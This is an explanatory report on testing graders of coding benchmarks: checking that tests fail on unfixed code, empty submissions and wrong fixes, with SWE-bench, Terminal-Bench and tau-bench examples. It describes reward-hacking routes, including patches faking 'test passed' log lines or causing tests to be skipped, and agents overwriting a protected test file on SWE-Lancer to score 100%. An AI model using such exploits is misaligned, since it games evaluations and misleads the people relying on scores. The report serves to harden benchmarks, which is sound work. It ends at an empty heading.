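# Reverse-Direction Tests for Code Changes: Checking That Tests Fail Without the Fix and on Wrong Fixes

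## How tests grade a code change, and how they can be wrong

A coding benchmark is a set of programming tasks whose answers are graded automatically, usually by running tests on the submitted code. Researchers use these benchmarks to compare language models that write software. The tests can be too weak and accept wrong code, or too narrow and reject correct code. Reverse-direction testing checks for weak tests by running them on code that should fail, either the program before the fix or a deliberately wrong fix.

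### From an issue to a score

The materials used to grade a code change come from ordinary software development. A codebase is the set of files that make up a program. Developers record its history as a series of commits, each a snapshot of every file, so anyone can restore an earlier version of the program. An issue is a written bug report or feature request. The developer who deals with it writes a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and add, and often writes tests as well. A test is a small program that runs a piece of the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected value. Programmers call this comparison an assertion.

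To turn this into a task, a benchmark's builders take the code from the commit just before the fix, called the base code. The fix that the developers merged becomes the reference patch, also called the gold patch. The model receives the issue and the base code, and has to write its own patch without seeing the reference patch or the tests that check it. The best-known benchmark of this kind, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), has 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects. On average, the codebase has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, excluding tests, and the reference patch changes 33 lines.

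The grader then applies the model's patch to the base code and runs the tests. In SWE-bench, a task counts as resolved if the patch applies cleanly and every test passes, with no partial credit, and the headline score is the percentage of tasks resolved. Every SWE-bench task has at least one fail-to-pass test, which fails on the base code and passes once the reference patch is applied. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the reference patch, and are included to catch patches that break something else. "Grader" here means the tests, the scripts that run them and the rule that combines the results into a score, and the scripts can be wrong even when the tests are correct.

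### Two kinds of error

A grader is a classifier that accepts or rejects submissions. It should accept those that do what the task asks and reject the rest. Passing a finite list of tests cannot prove that a submission does what the task asks, because a test suite samples only part of the range over which the program has to work (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026, *Patch correctness in automated program repair*).

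A grader can be wrong by passing an incorrect submission (a false accept) or failing a correct one (a false reject). Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, call these false positives and false negatives. They attribute false accepts to gaps in what the tests cover, and false rejects to tests that demand an exact error message or function name, or a behaviour that neither the instructions nor the codebase mentions.

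Both errors feed straight into the score. Suppose a model's patches are truly correct on a share *q* of tasks, the grader passes a share *a* of wrong patches, and it fails a share *r* of correct ones. The reported score is then

*q*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*)*a*.

With *a* and *r* both at 10%, a model that is right half the time scores exactly 50%, because the errors cancel. A model that is right 90% of the time scores 82%, and one that is right 10% of the time scores 18%. A plausible score is therefore poor evidence that the grader works. As models improve, false accepts inflate their scores less and false rejects lower them more, until a perfect model scores only 90%.

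Wu and colleagues point out that if a patch must pass every test, adding tests can shrink the set of accepted patches but not enlarge it. For a fixed batch of submissions, more tests may therefore reduce false accepts, but they can't reduce false rejects and may increase them.

### Four conditions

What should a good set of tests do, then? Four things:

1. The reference patch passes.
2. The base code fails.
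3. Wrong fixes fail, a wrong fix being any change other than the reference patch that does not do what the task asks.
4. Correct alternatives to the reference patch pass.

If the reference patch fails its tests, the task is broken, but a pass doesn't show that the tests check anything. A test that calls the function, ignores the result and reports success will pass on the reference patch, on the base code and on almost anything else that runs. It can still score well on the usual measure of coverage, which counts the lines of code that the tests execute. Running the test on the base code exposes the problem, because it passes there as well.

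The conditions about the reference patch and the base code each concern one program, so each takes one test run to check. The other two concern the endless possible wrong fixes and, for most tasks, many possible correct ones, most of which nobody has written. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 correct patches in which 45 differed in their text from the developers' own. Nobody can verify these two conditions in full, but testers can collect examples and try them, for instance by planting small errors in the correct fix, a technique known as mutation testing.

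Tests that meet the easy pair of conditions often fail the hard pair. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored tests written by language models against all four conditions on 619 tasks. The model with the best overall result, GPT-5.6-sol, wrote tests that failed on the base code and passed on the reference patch for 59.29% of the tasks. Its tests met those two conditions and also classified every other patch correctly for only 9.21%. This standard is strict, since each task has some 130 extra patches and no mistakes are allowed. The labels "correct" and "wrong" also come from the benchmarks' official tests, which have errors of their own. Still, the gap is too wide to be explained by a few misjudged patches, since the same model's tests rejected about half of the correct patches on average.

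### A worked example

A shop ships orders of 50 or more for free and charges a fee of 5 on all other orders. Order totals are whole numbers. The base code has a common bug. It gives free shipping only on orders above 50, so a customer who spends exactly 50 pays the fee. The correct fix changes "more than 50" to "50 or more".

Suppose the developer supplies three tests, which check that shipping costs 0 for an order of 60, 5 for an order of 20, and 0 for an order of 50. The table shows what each version of the code returns for these tests, with a fourth test added underneath.

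| Test | Correct fix (free from 50) | Base code (free above 50) | Wrong fix (free from 40) | Wrong fix (always free) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 gives 0 | 0, pass | 0, pass | 0, pass | 0, pass |
| 20 gives 5 | 5, pass | 5, pass | 5, pass | 0, **fail** |
| 50 gives 0 | 0, pass | 5, **fail** | 0, pass | 0, pass |
| *Result on these three tests* | accepted | rejected | accepted (false accept) | rejected |
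| 49 gives 5 | 5, pass | 5, pass | 0, **fail** | 0, **fail** |
| *Result on all four tests* | accepted | rejected | rejected | rejected |

The three original tests accept a wrong fix, even though they pass on the correct one and the test at 50 fails on the base code, as it should. A fix that gives free shipping from 40 upwards passes all three, and the shop loses the fee on every order from 40 to 49. Only the test for an order of 20 catches the always-free fix.

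A test suite needs to fail both on the base code and on wrong fixes, and a suite that does one may not do the other. The test at 49 rejects both wrong fixes but passes on the base code, which already charges 5 for an order of 49. Keeping only the tests that fail on the base code would remove it, and no other test rejects the free-from-40 fix. Conversely, a suite that keeps the tests at 60, 20 and 49 but drops the one at 50 rejects both wrong fixes but accepts the base code, so a model could pass by submitting no change.

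Because order totals are whole numbers, a patch that checks for "more than 49" instead of "50 or more" is also correct, and it passes all four tests. If someone tries to make the suite stricter by adding a test with an order of 49.50 and an expected fee of 5, the reference patch passes and the alternative fails. This is a false reject, because no customer can ever place such an order.

Even four tests can pass a wrong fix. A fix that gives free shipping from 50 to 60 but charges 5 again from 61 passes all of them. Perhaps nobody would write such an odd patch, but that is a judgement about which mistakes are likely, and it doesn't come from the tests.

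### Where the two checks come from

Programmers have long run tests on unfixed code. The habit is central to test-driven development, in which the test is written before the code. Shore, in *AoAD2 Practice*, quotes the rule as "Don't write any production code unless you have a failing test." Kent Beck, who did most to popularise the method, dates his "rediscovery" of it to 1994 or 1995. The common mistakes he lists in *Canon TDD* include writing tests without assertions and copying the program's own output into the test as the expected value, which makes the test pass even if the code is buggy.

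The test at 49 fits awkwardly into this routine because it already passes before the change. Beck does leave room for it, because the programmer begins by listing cases to cover, including existing behaviour that the change shouldn't disturb. But the routine doesn't include writing a bad fix on purpose to see whether the tests catch it. That check may be of little use to a programmer who is trying to get the code right, but it matters more when a program is searching for any change that makes the tests pass.

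Such programs existed well before language models could do the work. Researchers in automated program repair built tools that generate many small edits to a faulty program and keep any edit that makes all the tests pass. One of them, GenProg, was reported to repair 55 of 105 defects in real C programs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues reran the tests on the 414 patches behind that figure. They called a patch plausible if it gave correct outputs for every input in the test suite, and checked separately whether it was correct. Only 110 of the 414 patches were plausible. Five were correct, and they covered 2 of the 105 defects.

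Flaws in the grading scripts caused the drop from 414 to 110. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error, and did not check its output. For the language PHP, the script that graded each patch was written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a patch could corrupt the grading script's results.

Of the 110 plausible patches, only 5 were correct, and 104 amounted to deleting something or leaving a function early. Often the only test that touched a feature was the one that exposed its bug, so removing the feature made the failure go away. In one libtiff case, the patches removed a faulty check for integer overflow and reopened a known security hole. Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, while GenProg found plausible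 patches for 18 and correct ones for 2.

For most of these defects, exactly one test failed on the unpatched program. The tests therefore detected the original bug but still accepted many wrong fixes. When Qi and colleagues repaired the scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches and reran GenProg, it produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. The better tests removed the false accepts but did not help GenProg find correct fixes.

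In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, also from 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues measured the same weakness under tighter control. They collected 998 buggy versions of six small C programs from an introductory university course. Each program had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment, and a tool generated the other from a model solution. GenProg and a second repair tool, TrpAutoRepair, used only the instructor's tests to produce patches. The median patch from each tool passed all of the instructor's tests and 75% of the held-out tests. Smith and colleagues called this overfitting, the machine-learning term for fitting the given examples but missing the general rule. The students' own fixes overfitted too, and not significantly more or less than the tools' patches.

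One of their cases is similar to the shipping example. The task was to return the median of three numbers, and this time GenProg worked from the generated tests. Only one of the six tests had a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the third number happened to be the median. GenProg's patch included, in effect, the rule "if the second number is smaller than the first, return the third". The patch passed all six tests, but it returns 8 as the median of 6, 2 and 8, where the student's buggy original correctly returned 6.

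These programs were tiny and the tools crude by present standards, so the percentages don't carry over to language models. But language models' patches can also pass one set of tests and fail another. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) reports that of 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed model-written tests, 50 failed the benchmark's hidden tests. Deleting code can also still be enough to pass. *Reproducible Automated Program Repair Is Hard* (2026) reports that removing a single statement passes all the tests for 59 defects in Defects4J, a widely used collection of Java bugs. Those are 9.0% of the defects that the experiment could use.

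According to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), software-engineering researchers who report SWE-bench results typically separate correct patches from overfitting ones, while papers aimed at an AI audience give only the share of patches that passed the tests. Some authors use "plausible" only for patches that pass the tests but are wrong. This report uses the term in Qi's sense, in which a plausible patch may be right or wrong.

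Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, describe a plausible patch similar to those in the 2015 study. SymPy, a Python library for algebra, wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off. The reference patch fixed the check. The patch from an AI tool called CodeStory skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. It passed the benchmark's tests, even though it also accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates.

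## Running the tests on the unfixed code and on an empty submission

Someone has to write a wrong fix like CodeStory's before anyone can run tests on it, but every task already comes with the base code. That code contains the bug, so a test that passes on it has not detected the bug. Benchmark builders therefore use the base code to choose their tests, and many follow SWE-bench's procedure.

### The fail-to-pass procedure

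Jimenez and colleagues collected GitHub pull requests, which are sets of changes that developers propose to add to a project. They kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed at least one test file. A script then put changes to files with a word such as "tests" in their path into the test patch and the rest into the reference patch.

Each candidate then went through six steps:

1. Restore the base code and install it.
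2. Apply the test patch, which contains the developers' new and updated tests.
3. Run every test in the files that the test patch touches, and save the results.
4. Apply the reference patch.
5. Run the same tests again and save the results.
6. Sort each test by how its result changed.

The first run applies the new tests to the old code, because the project's old tests usually passed despite the bug. Comparing the runs sorts every test into one of four groups.

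| Without the reference patch | With the reference patch | Name | Role in grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Pass | Fail-to-pass | Must pass |
| Pass | Pass | Pass-to-pass | Must pass |
| Fail | Fail | Fail-to-fail | Ignored |
| Pass | Fail | Pass-to-fail | Ignored |

Jimenez and colleagues kept a candidate task only if it had at least one fail-to-pass test. They also dropped candidates whose first run reported a missing name, since the tests may depend on a function name that the issue never mentions. Grading ignores fail-to-fail and pass-to-fail tests because even the reference patch fails them.

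SWE-bench started with 93,139 pull requests. The checks on merging, issues and test files left 11,407 candidates, and running the tests removed about four in five of those, leaving 2,294 tasks. The share that remained varied widely between projects, with 44 of 84 candidates left for the Requests library and 57 of 787 for the code checker Pylint.

These figures don't show how often developers' tests miss the bug being fixed, because about half of the candidates dropped out when a patch did not apply, the old code did not install or the tests did not run. Jimenez and colleagues built one software environment for each release of a project rather than for each task, so a candidate with unusual requirements could fail for reasons unrelated to its tests.

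To grade a model, the scripts repeat the second run with the model's patch in place of the reference patch. If the model's patch does not apply, they try to repair its formatting and apply it again. A fail-to-pass or pass-to-pass test that is missing from the output counts as failed.

### What pass-to-pass tests add

Pass-to-pass tests guard against patches that pass the target tests by breaking something else, as many of GenProg's did. In the shipping example, the tests for 60, 20 and 49 are pass-to-pass, so SWE-bench's procedure would keep the test at 49 even though it passes on the base code.

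The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. About 60% of tasks have exactly one fail-to-pass test, so a single test is often the only evidence that a patch has fixed the issue. The pass-to-pass tests come only from the files that the test patch touches, so a patch that breaks a feature tested in another file can still pass.

An empty patch passes every pass-to-pass test, because those tests pass on the base code by definition. On a task with the median numbers of tests, it would pass 51 out of 52. If SWE-bench scored the share of tests passed, a model could get 98% on such a task without changing anything. SWE-bench instead requires every test to pass, so the empty patch fails the task, but only because of the fail-to-pass test.

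Jimenez and colleagues label a result "No-Op" when all the pass-to-pass tests pass and none of the fail-to-pass tests do. Patches that change the code can also get this result. Among the patches from their 2023 models that applied but did not resolve the task, most passed no fail-to-pass tests.

### Extra runs and repeated runs

The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists successors that extend SWE-bench to other programming languages, issues with images, and longer tasks. Several later benchmarks also changed the procedure.

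Some benchmarks add a third run. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which covers languages such as Java and C, keeps separate logs for the base code, the base code with the new tests, and the base code with both the new tests and the fix. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) does the same and calls the three states "base", "before" and "after".

The extra run on the untouched base code separates the effect of the new tests from the effect of the fix. Suppose a test passes on the base code, fails once the test patch is applied, and passes again after the fix. Judged by the last two runs alone, it looks like any other fail-to-pass test. The base run shows that the test already existed and that the developers changed its expected result.

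The third run also helps when the new tests stop the program from building, as often happens when an issue asks for a new feature. *SWE-Bench++* treats these cases separately from ordinary bug fixes, and *MobileDev-Bench* (2026) records "NONE" instead of "FAIL" for a test that can't run yet.

Builders can also repeat the runs, because some tests give random results. Suppose a test unrelated to the bug passes half the time. It has a 25% chance of failing on the unfixed code and passing on the fixed code, which would put it on the fail-to-pass list. An empty submission would later pass it half the time. If the builders do both runs three times and require the same pattern each time, the chance of this mistake drops to about 1.6%.

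*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) repeats its validation several times and keeps only the tasks whose results agree in every run. This filters out very erratic tests but not tests that fail rarely. A pass-to-pass test that fails once in 100 runs has a 94% chance of passing all three pairs of runs.

Matching the same test across runs can be difficult. *Multi-SWE-bench* found tests whose names changed from one run to the next because they contained a timestamp or a random suffix. Other names appeared in lower case in one log and upper case in another, so it converted every name to lower case.

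### Reading the results

A grader can tell whether a test run passed by reading its exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes, with zero meaning success. *SWE-Factory* (2025) grades this way, which suits an automatic pipeline that covers four languages, since most test tools print their results in different formats. But the whole run has only one exit code, so the grader can't use it to tell which test failed, or whether the cause was a missing fix or a broken feature.

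The alternative is to read the log and extract a result for each test. SWE-bench and *SWE-bench Goes Live!* do this with a separate parser for each project or test tool. But *Multi-SWE-bench* found that in some Java projects, tests that run at the same time mix their output in the log, and no fixed rule can separate it.

The tests execute the submitted code, so a patch could also print its own "test passed" lines to the log. The current grading code, in SWE-bench's *Harness API*, therefore checks the log against the exit code. It rejects the run if the exit code signals an error but the log lists no failed test.

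Comments in the same code describe two more ways for a submission to get full marks without passing any fail-to-pass test. Test tools let a program skip a test, for example when some component is missing. Without a special rule, a skipped fail-to-pass test would count as neither a success nor a failure. A patch that caused all of them to be skipped would then leave the grader with an empty list, which the formula scores as 100%. The code now counts skipped fail-to-pass tests as failures, though it still accepts skipped pass-to-pass tests.

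In the other case, which involves six JavaScript projects, the grader counts a test as passed unless it is listed as failed in the log. If the tests need a web browser and the browser does not start, no tests run, so the log contains no failures and every test counts as passed. The grader now rejects a run if there is no sign that the tests started.

In both cases the tests could be perfectly good, and a check on each individual test would find nothing wrong.

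### Submitting nothing to the whole grader

To catch faults like these, builders can run complete submissions through the same scripts that grade models. A null submission, which changes nothing, should fail, and the reference solution should pass. Both checks are necessary because a grader that rejects everything would pass the first, and one that accepts everything would pass the second.

On SWE-bench, an empty patch repeats the first of the two runs used to select the tests. It should therefore fail every task, unless a test behaves randomly or the grading scripts parse the results differently.

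Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, accepts a task only if its tests fail for an agent that does nothing and pass for the task's reference script. An agent is a language model that can run commands and see their output. It works in a container, an isolated copy of a computer system, and the tests inspect the container after the agent finishes.

*Veritas* (2026) repeated both checks on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and on a related science benchmark, TB-Science. On Terminal-Bench, the reference script failed its own tests on 22 of 66 tasks and gave no verdict on 10 more, and one environment did not build. These failures occurred in the experimenters' own setup, so they show that a reference solution can stop passing when somebody else runs it, but they don't prove that the tasks were broken when Terminal-Bench accepted them. The do-nothing agent failed every time on the 33 remaining Terminal-Bench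 tasks and on 39 tasks from TB-Science.

A working reference solution also helps when agents keep failing a task. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) advises task writers to check whether such a task is hard or merely unfair, for instance because the instructions leave something out. Its suggestions include running the reference solution and then trying the tests by hand inside the container. A task writer can also turn a failed agent's log into an alternative solution script and step through it.

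### A dummy program in place of the base code

Some benchmarks have no unfixed code to test. In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a model receives a compiled program and its documentation, but no source code, and must write source code that reproduces the program's behaviour. Yang and colleagues therefore use a dummy program in place of the unfixed code.

A model-driven agent writes the tests by running the original program on many inputs and recording what the program does. Yang and colleagues keep only the tests that pass on the original program every time and fail on the dummy.

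Many of the agent's early tests were weak. One ran a program with its help option and checked only that it exited without an error, so it would pass on almost any program that didn't crash. Another looked for an asterisk anywhere in the output. A third caught its own errors and ignored them.

Yang and colleagues wrote a script that flags about twenty such patterns, and had the agent revise the flagged tests. They also gave the agent the results of running its tests on the original program and on the dummy. Together these steps cut the average share of tests that the dummy passed from 18.5% to 3.7%. Four leading models' pass rates were 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the resulting tests than on tests written without this feedback. The weak tests had been inflating every model's score, but the models' ranking stayed the same, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

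Discarding every test that the dummy passes can remove useful tests. Suppose the dummy prints nothing, and the original program prints nothing when its input file is empty. A test of that behaviour passes on the dummy and is discarded, even though it would catch a faulty rebuild that prints an error message. SWE-bench would keep the equivalent test as pass-to-pass.

Strictness is better justified for ProgramBench, because it reports the share of tests passed as well as the share of tasks fully solved. Tests that pass on the dummy would give every submission some unearned credit in the share of tests passed. They would not inflate the count of fully solved tasks, because solving a task requires passing every test.

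### When doing nothing is the right answer

In τ-bench, an agent acts as a customer-service worker for an airline or a shop. It talks to a simulated customer and can look up and change database records. At the end, the scorer compares the database with the correct final version and, on some tasks, also checks the agent's replies for required text.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It scored 38% on the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o. They report that a do-nothing agent passes 6% of the retail tasks.

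The cause was a set of deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow anyone to change. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that never reads the request also leaves the database unchanged, so the scorer passes it too.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, later ran τ-bench's released scorer on an empty run and found that the run passes 5 of 115 retail tasks, or about 4%. These tasks require no change to the database and no particular text in the reply. Zhu and colleagues' earlier figure of 6%, or about 7 tasks, may be higher because they counted impossible tasks, and an empty run would fail any impossible task that also requires some text.

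The scorer did better on tasks that gave it something to check. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted one database change in a recorded run that had earned full marks, the score fell to zero. A run with a wrong answer in the reply also scored zero. The problem only affects tasks whose correct final state is the same as the starting state. *Veritas* describes the same mechanism in the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, where an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison if the correct outcome is no change.

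SWE-bench avoids this problem by leaving out tasks where the right response is to change nothing. Such tasks have no fail-to-pass test, so the procedure discards them. As a result, SWE-bench can't measure whether a model recognises a report that needs no fix.

Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It covers whether completing a task requires the ability being measured, whether the grader's verdict matches actual success, and whether the benchmark's developers report its weaknesses. Its items include an automatic solver that shows the tasks can be done, and published scores for trivial agents. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, seven had problems with their tasks, seven with their grading, and all ten fell short on reporting.

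The review found that empty replies also passed some tasks in WebArena, where agents carry out jobs on websites. When the correct answer was "N/A", the language model that judges the replies accepted an empty one. Trial runs also revealed a flaw in CVE-Bench, which asks agents to attack websites. One type of attack counts as successful if the website contacts a forbidden server. Agents passed this test so consistently that the team became suspicious and found that an agent could contact the server directly, without attacking anything. Fixing this lowered the agents' success rates by 10%.

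### What a clean result proves

If the null submission fails and the reference solution passes, the grader distinguishes the reference solution from an empty submission. This rules out some serious faults, including a suite that never ran and tests with no assertions. It doesn't show whether the grader correctly judges submissions between those two extremes, where a model's submission usually falls. Every SWE-bench task went through the fail-to-pass procedure, including the one whose tests accepted CodeStory's wrong patch.

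A do-nothing agent also can't reveal exploits that require an agent to act. Zhu and colleagues found that agents on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, could reach the password-protected file that held the tests and replace its contents without the password. By putting in a test that always passes, an agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

*Veritas* also ran the official tests on altered reference scripts, for example with a line removed, for the same tasks where the do-nothing agent had always failed. On Terminal-Bench the tests accepted 44 of 133 altered scripts, of which 34 still met every requirement of the task and 10 did not. On TB-Science the tests accepted 46 of 146, of which 5 did not meet every requirement.

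Zhang and colleagues found a more extreme case in ComtradeBench, their own benchmark, which asks agents to download and clean up trade records. The scorer gave 0.648 out of 1 to a tidy submission with no records and 0.987 to the correct records. With a pass mark between those scores, the two basic checks would have revealed no problem. But a submission containing only invented records also scored 0.987, because the scorer checked the format and the agent's own account of its work but never compared the records with the true ones.

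## When a test fails on the unfixed code for the wrong reason

A test can fail on the base code without detecting the bug. Many benchmarks record only whether a test passed. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (Kusama, Nakashima et al., 2026) allows two outcomes, pass and fail. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) counts a test as failed if it throws any error, whether or not an assertion caused it. At least five different events can therefore produce the same "fail" on the base code.

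| What happens on the base code | Example from the shipping program | What the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| An assertion is false | An order of 50 costs 5 instead of 0 | The program doesn't behave as the test expects |
| A name does not exist | The test uses a constant that only the reference patch adds | The patch adds that name |
| The build breaks | The compiler rejects the test file, so nothing runs | The new tests don't fit the old code |
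| The environment is faulty | A library that the program needs is not installed | Nothing about the fix |
| The result is random | The test calls a server that sometimes answers too late | Nothing about the fix |

Only a failed assertion shows that the test checks the relevant behaviour, unless the issue is about a crash. A test that triggers that crash has reproduced the bug, so the crash can count as the same kind of evidence.

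### SWE-Factory and error2pass

*SWE-Factory* measured how often an automatic check accepts tests that fail for the wrong reason. Its pipeline used language-model agents to build an environment and a test script for each of 671 issues from 12 projects in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript. Three models each attempted every issue. The pipeline then ran each script with and without the reference patch, and accepted the task if the exit code signalled failure without the patch and success with it.

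The researchers checked the results by hand. In all 2,085 logs they read, the exit code matched their judgment of whether the run had passed. They then judged 1,030 tasks, some of which share an issue because the three models worked on the same set of issues. The automatic check accepted 778 tasks and rejected 252. Of the accepted tasks, 718 were genuine, a precision of 0.92. The check rejected no genuine tasks, so its recall was 1.00.

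All 60 wrongly accepted tasks had the same fault, which *SWE-Factory* calls error2pass. The tests could not run before the patch and passed after it.

In one example from attrs, a Python library for writing classes, the reference patch adds a function, `to_bool`, and the updated test file imports it. On the base code, that import fails while the test tool loads the file, so none of the 21 tests run. With the reference patch, all 21 run and pass. The automatic check tests only whether each exit code is zero, so it gives the same result here as it would for a repaired bug.

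But we can't tell from the failed run whether any of the 21 tests checks `to_bool` properly, because Python never reached their assertions. The failed import would also block any tests in the file for functions that already worked.

A task like this can also reject correct work. A model that never sees the tests might write the same function and call it `to_boolean`, and the import would fail again. *SWE-Factory* therefore recommends leaving error2pass tasks out of benchmarks. I would not go quite that far on this evidence, because

 

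it rests on one worked case, and rejecting `to_boolean` is fair if the issue asks for `to_bool` by name. *SWE-Factory* doesn't measure how many correct patches such tasks reject. SWE-bench's builders tried to drop these tasks as well, though OpenAI's audits later found one from Pylint that had slipped through.

### A test that checks only a name

As an example of how bad such a test can be, suppose the shipping program's reference patch also names the threshold, `FREE_FROM = 50`, and the developer adds a test that imports `FREE_FROM` and asserts nothing.

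| Test | Base code | Reference patch | Wrong fix (adds the constant, still charges at 50) | Correct fix (no constant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imports `FREE_FROM`, asserts nothing | error | pass | pass (**false accept**) | error (**false reject**) |
| 50 gives 0 | fail | pass | fail | pass |

The import test counts as fail-to-pass. If it is the only such test, a model can solve the task by adding one line that the program never uses. A model that fixes the bug without inventing the same constant gets no credit.

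Few developers would write a test that asserts nothing, but an import at the top of an ordinary test file can cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the file imports a constant that the fix adds, and tests orders of 60, 20 and 49, but the developer forgot to test 50, where the bug occurs. The import fails on the base code, so the procedure lists all three tests as fail-to-pass, even though none of them detects the bug. A patch that adds the constant but leaves the bug in place passes all three.

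### Why compiled languages make this worse

Python looks up a name only when it reaches the line that uses it, so a missing function often breaks one test without affecting the others. In Java, Rust or C++, the code must compile before any test can run, so one undefined name can stop every test compiled with it.

Ahmed, Shinnar and colleagues (2026), in *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues*, describe this difference and count a build error as a test failure in their Java benchmark. *Multi-SWE-bench* lists the same problem among the difficulties its builders met. Because it records missing results separately from failures, its statistics give an idea of the scale. These are the average numbers of tests per task in four of its projects:

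| Project | Language | Fail before the fix, pass after | No result before the fix, pass after |
|---|---|---|---|
| clap | Rust | 3.1 | 378.8 |
| tokio | Rust | 0.0 | 287.4 |
| logstash | Java | 1.9 | 256.2 |
| nlohmann/json | C++ | 0.0 | 42.9 |

A typical fix doesn't change what hundreds of tests check, so broken builds probably explain most of the missing results. The zeros are odd, because the stated selection rule requires at least one test that fails before the fix and passes after it. There are 55 tasks from nlohmann/json and their average rounds to 0.0, so nearly all of them must have qualified through tests that gave no result.

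Kusama and colleagues built their benchmark from the same source but kept only the two outcomes. In Rust, an average of 75.8 out of 76.1 developer-written tests per task go from fail to pass, compared with 2.2 out of 3.9 in Python. The share across all languages is about 87%, which they take as a sign that most of the tests directly distinguish buggy code from fixed code. That conclusion is doubtful for Rust, since a broken build would give the same numbers. But a high share doesn't prove that builds broke, because all 4.6 tests per task also go from fail to pass in JavaScript, which needs no such compilation step.

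Compilation also causes test failures unrelated to missing names. Zan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-bench-java*, started with 1,979 candidate tasks and could compile only 308. Of those, 137 had a fail-to-pass test and no test that the fix broke, and 91 remained after ten developers reviewed them. To save time, the team compiled some code in advance and applied patches on top. This sometimes broke the build, so a test could fail because of how the team had prepared the project.

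### Separating errors from failed assertions

The most direct remedy is to record errors and failures separately and require at least one real failure on the base code. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write a log parser for each project, and the parser labels every test as pass, fail or error. Writing the parsers by hand would be slow because the collection covers 3,617 projects in 20 programming languages.

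Sometimes the exit code is enough to distinguish a failed test from one that couldn't run. The Python tool pytest returns 1 if a test fails and 2 if it can't load a test file, so a stricter check of the exit code could have caught the attrs case. Maven, a common build tool for Java, returns 1 for both a failed test and a failed build, so its exit code can't distinguish them.

The word "error" means different things in different test tools. If the program crashes in the middle of a test, pytest reports a failure, but Python's built-in unittest reports an error. A rule that discards every error would therefore throw out many genuine crash bugs in projects that use unittest.

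The larger problem is the loss of tasks that add new features, because their tests nearly always mention names that don't exist yet. *SWE-Bench++* keeps these tasks. Unlike *SWE-Factory*, it counts a failed build as confirmation that the feature was absent if the base code doesn't build with the new tests because a name is missing. It then lists the new tests that pass after the fix as fail-to-pass. In a sample of 488 tasks, 38.5% of the issues were feature requests, compared with about 9% in SWE-bench.

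That does increase coverage, but the broken build shows only that a name was missing, not whether the tests check what the feature does. The disagreement also affects how to read *SWE-Factory*'s precision of 0.92, because someone who accepts missing names as valid failures would count many of its 60 mistakes as good tasks.

In *SWE-Next*, Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compare only tests that appear in both runs. If the two runs have no test names in common, they compare whole test files instead, which could let some import errors back in. They ran 102,582 pairs of before-and-after versions and kept 2,308, or 2.2%. This strictness about errors explains only part of the loss. Setup failed for 2.5% of the pairs and the test run failed for 20.8%, while 74.5% showed no improvement in any test.

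### Adding a stub

Builders can keep a feature task and still get a meaningful run on the base code by adding a stub, a placeholder that defines the missing name without implementing the feature. In the shipping program, the stub is the line `FREE_FROM = 50`, with the rest of the base code unchanged. The import now succeeds. The test at 50 fails on its assertion, as it should, and the tests at 60, 20 and 49 pass. The test that asserts nothing also passes, which shows that it doesn't detect the missing feature.

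The base code with a stub is in effect a simple wrong fix, since it has the right names but the wrong behaviour. Running the tests on it shows whether they detect that behaviour, which the import error had kept them from checking.

The choice of stub affects the result. If a stub for `to_bool` returns `None`, a test that expects a true value for "yes" fails, which is useful. But a test that accepts any value Python treats as false for "no" passes, though it may still be worth keeping as a pass-to-pass test. If the stub raises an error instead, most tests fail before they reach an assertion, and the run is no more informative than the original import error.

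*Lost at C* (2022), a study of programmers working with AI assistants, used template code in which every unwritten function returned a failure code. Some tests expected a failure, so untouched code could pass them. The researchers therefore also required that the participant had changed the code.

Stubs take more work in compiled languages because their types have to match. *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes a tool that does part of this automatically for C and C++. It tries to compile a function, reads the compiler errors about missing names and adds a declaration for each one. However, it only checks that the code compiles, and a stub that has to run also needs a body.

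A stub can also break the build it was meant to repair. *Library-Aware Doubles and Iterative Repair for Large Language Model-Generated Unit Tests* (2026), a paper on firmware, warns that a new stub may clash with an existing definition of the same name. Its workflow therefore checks for an existing helper before writing a new one.

### Stating the required names

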